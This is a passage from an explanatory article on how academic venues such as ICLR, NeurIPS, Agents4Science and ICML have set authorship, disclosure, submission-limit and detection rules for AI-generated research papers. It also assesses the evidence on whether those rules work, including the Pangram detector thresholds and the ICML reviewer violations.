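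The leading AI companies have not followed the Declaration. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* that OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author. Fortnow describes an early case in which a paper on a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős listed "OpenAI" as its only author. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told him that the whole company had achieved the result and that it would be wrong to single out the people who prompted the model and checked the proof at the end. Fortnow agreed in this case but expected trouble with later ones. Michael Harris, a mathematician who helped to draft the Declaration, objects in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* that OpenAI's approach contradicts both the Declaration and the official policy of the Association for Computing Machinery,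 a major publisher of computer science.

### Credit and responsibility for errors

Much of this disagreement arises because readers use the author list to see who did the work and also to find out who will correct or retract the paper if it turns out to be wrong. Human authors normally do both, so the difference rarely mattered before.

Gowers's example is a good argument for crediting whoever did the work. If a system finds a problem and solves it, a paper that credits only the people who switched it on misleads its readers. Publishers are also right to base their rule on who can answer for errors. Carl cannot investigate a complaint about a paper it wrote last year or lose its reputation over a careless mistake, but Autoscience can. By the same reasoning, publishers have little ground for refusing a company as an author, since a company can issue a correction, although a reader with a question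 would still want the name of a person.

Under a ban on AI authors, the only people who could sign a paper like Carl's are staff who, by Autoscience's own account of the full-length paper, made minor edits to citations and formatting. Researchers would normally object to people taking authorship for so little. Luo and colleagues also worry that the acceptances of 2025 will encourage unscrupulous researchers to pad their CVs by submitting questionable AI-generated papers under their own names, which a ban on AI authors does nothing to prevent.

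Pennock's division of duties is a better solution. People sign the paper because they are accountable for it, and a separate statement describes the AI's contribution. For Carl's first paper, that statement would have listed the related-work section and language polishing as human work, and the hypothesis and experiments as Carl's. Autoscience gave much of this information to the press but, as far as anyone has shown, not to the workshops.

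Some mathematicians want credit to matter less. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect AI to move their profession away from an "ownership culture" built on priority and publication records. They propose that departments judge candidates more by talks, discussion and oral examination, and stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. There is similar reason to doubt an accepted paper when a company uses it as evidence of what its system can do. Investors or researchers who want to know how good Carl is would learn more by giving it a problem they chose themselves and reading the logs.

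## What rules did conferences adopt for AI-written papers?

ICLR published its rules on language models in August 2025, five months after Autoscience withdrew Carl's papers and said that organizers might need time to write guidelines. More rules followed over the next year, but conferences disagreed about what the problem was. ICLR asked mostly about AI's role in the research, while one NeurIPS track objected to its use in writing the papers.

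### The ban on AI-written tiny papers

ICLR told people proposing workshops for 2026 that they could not accept AI-generated papers in their tiny and short paper tracks, the format in which Carl's first papers were accepted. The stated reason was that tiny and short papers are "a participatory initiative". An AI-written paper may not involve a newcomer. ICLR did not mention Carl, and there is no direct evidence that Carl caused the ban, although it came within months of the dispute.

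Authors could still use AI for help if the submission was "primarily human-authored". ICLR set no threshold for "primarily" and referred organizers to guidance from NYU and MIT. A student whose chatbot wrote most of the code and a first draft could not tell from the rule alone whether the paper was allowed.

Organizers who ignored the ban risked losing their workshop. ICLR (2026) asked the reviewers of workshop proposals to check each one's policy on language models, and accepted 40 of 135 proposals. But the reviewers were checking organizers' plans, before any papers had arrived. The AI for Peace workshop, one of those accepted, passed the rule on to its authors, allowing AI assistance but not AI-generated papers. ICLR's call for 2027 workshops does not repeat the ban, though it refers organizers to a separate guide for the detailed constraints.

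### Disclosure at the main conference

For its 2026 main conference, ICLR required authors to disclose any use of a language model, both in the paper and in the submission form, and held them responsible for the model's errors. Authors who broke either rule risked desk rejection. ICLR recommended the same policy to workshop organizers but did not require it.

Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference had "strict rules" against purely AI-written papers. The written policy contains no such ban. For the "extreme case" in which a language model produces an entire piece of research, the program chairs ask only that a human author be accountable for it. Sui's account is right if "purely" means that no person signs the paper. But under the policy, someone could submit a paper that an AI system had researched and written, as long as they disclosed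 this and took responsibility for its errors.

For 2027, ICLR made the disclosure a mandatory section of every paper. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* divides research into tasks where authors must disclose AI's help and tasks where ICLR only recommends it. Some of the closest pairs are:

| Authors must disclose | ICLR recommends disclosing |
|---|---|
| Proposing or refining hypotheses | Brainstorming and finding research topics |
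| Designing experiments | Suggesting experimental parameters |
| Implementing methods | Creating or editing software code |
| Interpreting results | Summarizing or analysing existing literature |
| Translation | Drafting parts of the paper |

The boundary between the columns is unclear in places. Implementing a machine learning method nearly always means writing code, so an author could reasonably put the same work in either column. The last row is surprising because an author may have AI draft the text without disclosing it.

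The new section is part of the paper, so reviewers can read it, and review remains double-blind. A statement that AI proposed the hypothesis does not reveal whose AI it was or who submitted the paper. This removes much of the conflict between disclosure and blind review that Autoscience could have cited in 2025. Sakana's worry about prejudice remains, but the statement carries less stigma because every paper must include one than it would if only a few papers were labeled.

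### Venues that invite AI authors

Workshops could also welcome AI-written papers outside the tiny and short tracks. In its 2026 guide, ICLR asked organizers who wanted AI systems as primary authors or reviewers to explain this in their proposals. It suggested that they describe the permitted systems, what the AI would do, and the human oversight they expected. The 2027 call still requires organizers to state AI's role, and ICLR promises them tools for flagging AI-generated papers and reviews.

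Agents4Science went further and required an AI system as first author. Researchers at Stanford and the company Together AI held this one-day online conference in October 2025. It resembled the workshop Autoscience had planned for NeurIPS. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, 62 of them incomplete. Three language models reviewed the other 253. A human expert then read each of the 79 highest-scoring papers, and the organizers accepted 48.

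This saved a lot of human work. Three human reviewers per paper would have written 759 reviews, and the experts wrote about a tenth of that. The AI reviewers were a rough filter. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the human expert suspected that it reported only the favourable results.

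Authors also stated how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages, from the hypothesis to the writing. AI did at least 95 percent of the work at every stage in 23.3 percent of submissions but only 14.9 percent of accepted papers. This works out to an acceptance rate of about 12 percent for the almost fully automated papers and 21 percent for the rest. The numbers are small enough for chance to explain the gap, and AI's share of the work was self-reported. The *AiraXiv* (2026) platform recorded a similar pattern at the International Conference on AI Scientists, another venue open to AI authors, which accepted 31.7 percent of its 82 AI-generated papers and half of its 32 human-written ones.

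Invented references were a more obvious weakness. Bianchi and colleagues used a program to search the web for every cited work, and it found matches for all the references in only 44 percent of submissions. Some of the missing works may exist where the search did not reach. Still, the human co-authors had reason to check their references, since they knew the conference would be studying AI's mistakes.

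Other developers of automated systems used Agents4Science as its organizers intended. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) describe a system that starts from a published paper and tries to improve on its method. They submitted the system's work to Agents4Science. They also asked permission from the researchers whose papers it built on, which none of the rules required.

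### Limits on submissions

ICLR's 2027 rules also limit the number of papers per author, whether or not AI wrote them. Each author can appear on at most 20 papers. Only one of those can have no author qualified to review, meaning that none of its authors has published at a major venue on ICLR's list. If an author exceeds either limit, ICLR desk-rejects their papers at random until they comply.

The one-paper limit is likely to affect far more people. According to ICLR's program chairs, about 20 percent of submissions in 2026 had no qualified reviewer among their authors. The conference desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers by program committee members. Fewer than 0.2 percent of authors had submitted more than 20 papers. The chairs find it hard to imagine contributing meaningfully to 20 papers, but they did not want to punish junior researchers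 whose supervisors put their own names on every paper.

Even under the cap, a prolific author can receive many more reviews than they write. Anyone with three or more papers must review at least six papers, so a sole author with 20 papers could owe six reviews and receive 60 if each paper gets three.

The chairs admit that the limits will hurt some good researchers, including those from other fields who have published outside the listed venues. The limits also give newcomers a reason to offer co-authorship to someone qualified who did none of the work. An AI company could escape the one-paper limit by hiring one published researcher.

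ICLR also names every paper's authors after review, even if the paper is rejected. The practice is old, but the chairs consider it especially valuable now, because people who ask for a reviewer's time should be willing to stand behind what they submitted. If authors withdraw a paper after the submission deadline, it stays online and their names appear immediately. Being named should deter a researcher who cares about their reputation, but is a weaker deterrent for a startup that wants attention. ICLR will announce its 2027 decisions on 9 December 2026, so it is too early to know how the limits have worked.

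### Do authors tell the truth?

Disclosure rules depend on authors' honesty, and journal authors have a poor record of disclosing AI use. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, studied 5,114 journals and found that 70 percent had adopted AI policies, most of which required disclosure. The policies had not slowed the growth of AI-assisted writing. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reports that only 76 of the more than 75,000 papers the researchers examined disclosed the use of AI writing tools. The total includes papers with no AI use to disclose, but even among those the researchers suspected of using AI, only about one in 40 included a disclosure.

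Editors do not always act when a reviewer complains. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026) writes that three reputable journals sent him largely or substantially AI-generated papers within two months. All three journals required disclosure, but each paper's statement was missing or incomplete. When he told the editors, they said they would do nothing, and some said their publisher had forbidden formal enforcement. Munger does not name the journals and judged the papers by their style, so nobody else can check his account. But the refusal to investigate that he describes is a problem even if he was wrong about one of the papers.

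Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, argues that disclosure rules burden honest authors, who have to explain themselves and then face suspicion, while dishonest authors don't disclose. He still requires disclosures from his own students. His objection is strongest where nobody checks, but ICLR did check in 2026. It used detectors to find suspicious papers, then passed them to area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewers. ICLR acted only if the chairs found concrete evidence, such as invented references. This protects authors from a detector's mistakes, but careful authors who hide AI's role leave no such evidence.

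### The NeurIPS position papers

In 2026, the chairs of the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field, relied much more heavily on a detector. NeurIPS let authors use AI in their research but required people to write the papers themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. The chairs reasoned that a reviewer cannot tell whether an author has checked AI-generated text, so the reviewer has to check it. A detector suits this rule better than it suits ICLR's, because AI's part in a hypothesis leaves no trace in the prose.

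The chairs used Pangram, which divides a paper into passages of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags a passage if the probability exceeds 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of passages flagged. In the first run, 273 of 969 submissions scored 100 percent. Pangram might flag a long passage because of a few sentences, so the chairs switched to passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring 90 percent or more then fell from 42.7 to 12.7 percent.

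They combined the scores with other information about the authors:

| Pangram score | Additional condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | Desk rejection | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had submitted several solo papers, or had another desk rejection | Desk rejection | 79 |
| At least 50% | Authors denied using AI or made no declaration | Desk rejection | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Request for evidence | 123 |

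The chairs desk-rejected 178 papers, or 18.4 percent of submissions, normally without appeal. Authors had until 15 June to show that people had developed the content of another 123 papers, or 12.7 percent.

The chairs had first tested the detector, Pangram, on 159 papers from a 2022 conference on fairness and accountability, written before ChatGPT existed. None scored as high as 50 percent. The chairs also had GPT-5.5 edit or rewrite ten passages from those papers in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the passages after permitted edits, but it did flag text from clearly forbidden uses.

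These tests are encouraging but small. With no errors in 159 papers, the true error rate could still be nearly 2 percent, or about 18 papers in a track of this size. With ten passages, the error rate for any one kind of edit could be as high as 26 percent. The 2022 papers were also tested with the long passages, but the chairs used the short ones to decide whom to reject.

One rejected researcher made a similar complaint about validation. PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector* reports that this researcher ran Pangram on papers by the track's chairs and got scores between 24 and 69 percent, but did not claim that AI had written them. All the scores are below 80 percent, though the highest would be enough to reject an author who had declared no AI use. The comparison would be stronger evidence against the detector if the papers predated ChatGPT, because the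 scores would then have to be errors.

The thresholds are also somewhat circular. If an author truthfully denies using AI, the paper is rejected at 50 percent, while a paper whose author admits to some use is not rejected below 80 percent. The denial counts against the author only because the chairs already trust the score. Another desk rejection also counts as supporting evidence, although it may itself have been based on a Pangram score.

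Independent evidence supports the chairs better than their own tests do. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago working paper, audited four detectors, three of them commercial. Chicago Booth, the university's business school, reports that only Pangram met strict error limits across all the AI models tested. One such limit would allow a detector to wrongly flag at most 0.5 percent of human writing, or about five papers if people had written all 969. The researchers warn that the detectors' performance will change as language models and tools for disguising AI text improve, and they recommend regular audits.

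Text that mixes human and AI writing is harder to judge. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer combined the two in dozens of trials and always got a verdict of entirely human or entirely AI. The NeurIPS papers received intermediate scores, perhaps because they contain many more passages, but the chairs acknowledge that a score of 80 percent does not mean AI wrote 80 percent of the words.

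The chairs respond to such doubts by saying that authors should bear the burden of proof. Authors allowed to appeal had to supply a version history showing the paper before AI edits, after AI edits and as submitted, and show that AI had added no new substance. An author who never used AI would have no before-and-after versions to supply, although the chairs said they might consider equivalent evidence. NeurIPS does not appear to have published the results of the appeals, which would have been the best available check on the 123 borderline cases.

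Munger thinks running every article through the AI detector Pangram is plausible, but he would rather have editors desk-reject papers for bad prose, which doesn't require proving who wrote them. He estimates that sending a paper out for review takes an editor about 20 times as long as desk-rejecting it. Desk rejection would stop a lot of careless work, but not a competent paper by an undisclosed AI system, which is what the argument over Carl was about.

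### Carl under the new rules

ICLR's 2026 guide would have barred Carl's tiny papers because even the first, which staff helped to write, was hardly "primarily human-authored". The full-length paper of April 2025 could have gone to a workshop that had chosen to allow AI authors.

At the main conference, Autoscience could have submitted Carl's work with a human author and a disclosure. Under the 2027 list, it would have had to disclose that AI proposed the hypotheses, implemented the methods and interpreted the results, but not that Carl drafted the text. The chairs of the NeurIPS position track, by contrast, would have rejected a paper in Carl's prose but could have accepted one that a person wrote from Carl's ideas.

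The 20-paper cap would not have affected four submissions. The one-paper limit might have, depending on whether anyone at Autoscience had published at a listed venue. ICLR's withdrawal rule would have mattered more, because authors at the main conference can withdraw only until decisions are announced, and Autoscience withdrew Carl's papers after they were accepted. Sakana's plan to keep its papers off the public site would also have been impossible at the main conference.

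None of these rules requires a conference to ask reviewers whether they are willing to review AI-written papers. Organizers of an ICLR workshop open to AI authors tell the conference about AI's role, but the 2026 guide does not require them to let reviewers opt out, which Sakana's workshop allowed. At the main conference, reviewers use the abstracts to say which papers they would like to review, before the full papers and their AI statements are due. The experts at Agents4Science did have a choice, because the conference was openly about AI authors and they could decline the invitation.

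The closest rule to a consent requirement covers reviewers' use of AI. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) explains that the conference assigned reviewers to a policy banning language models only if they had said they would accept it. ICML then found that 506 of them had used one anyway, and rejected 497 submissions connected to those reviewers. A person checked every case, and ICML did not use generic detectors. A conference could similarly ask reviewers on its sign-up form whether they agree to review AI-written papers.
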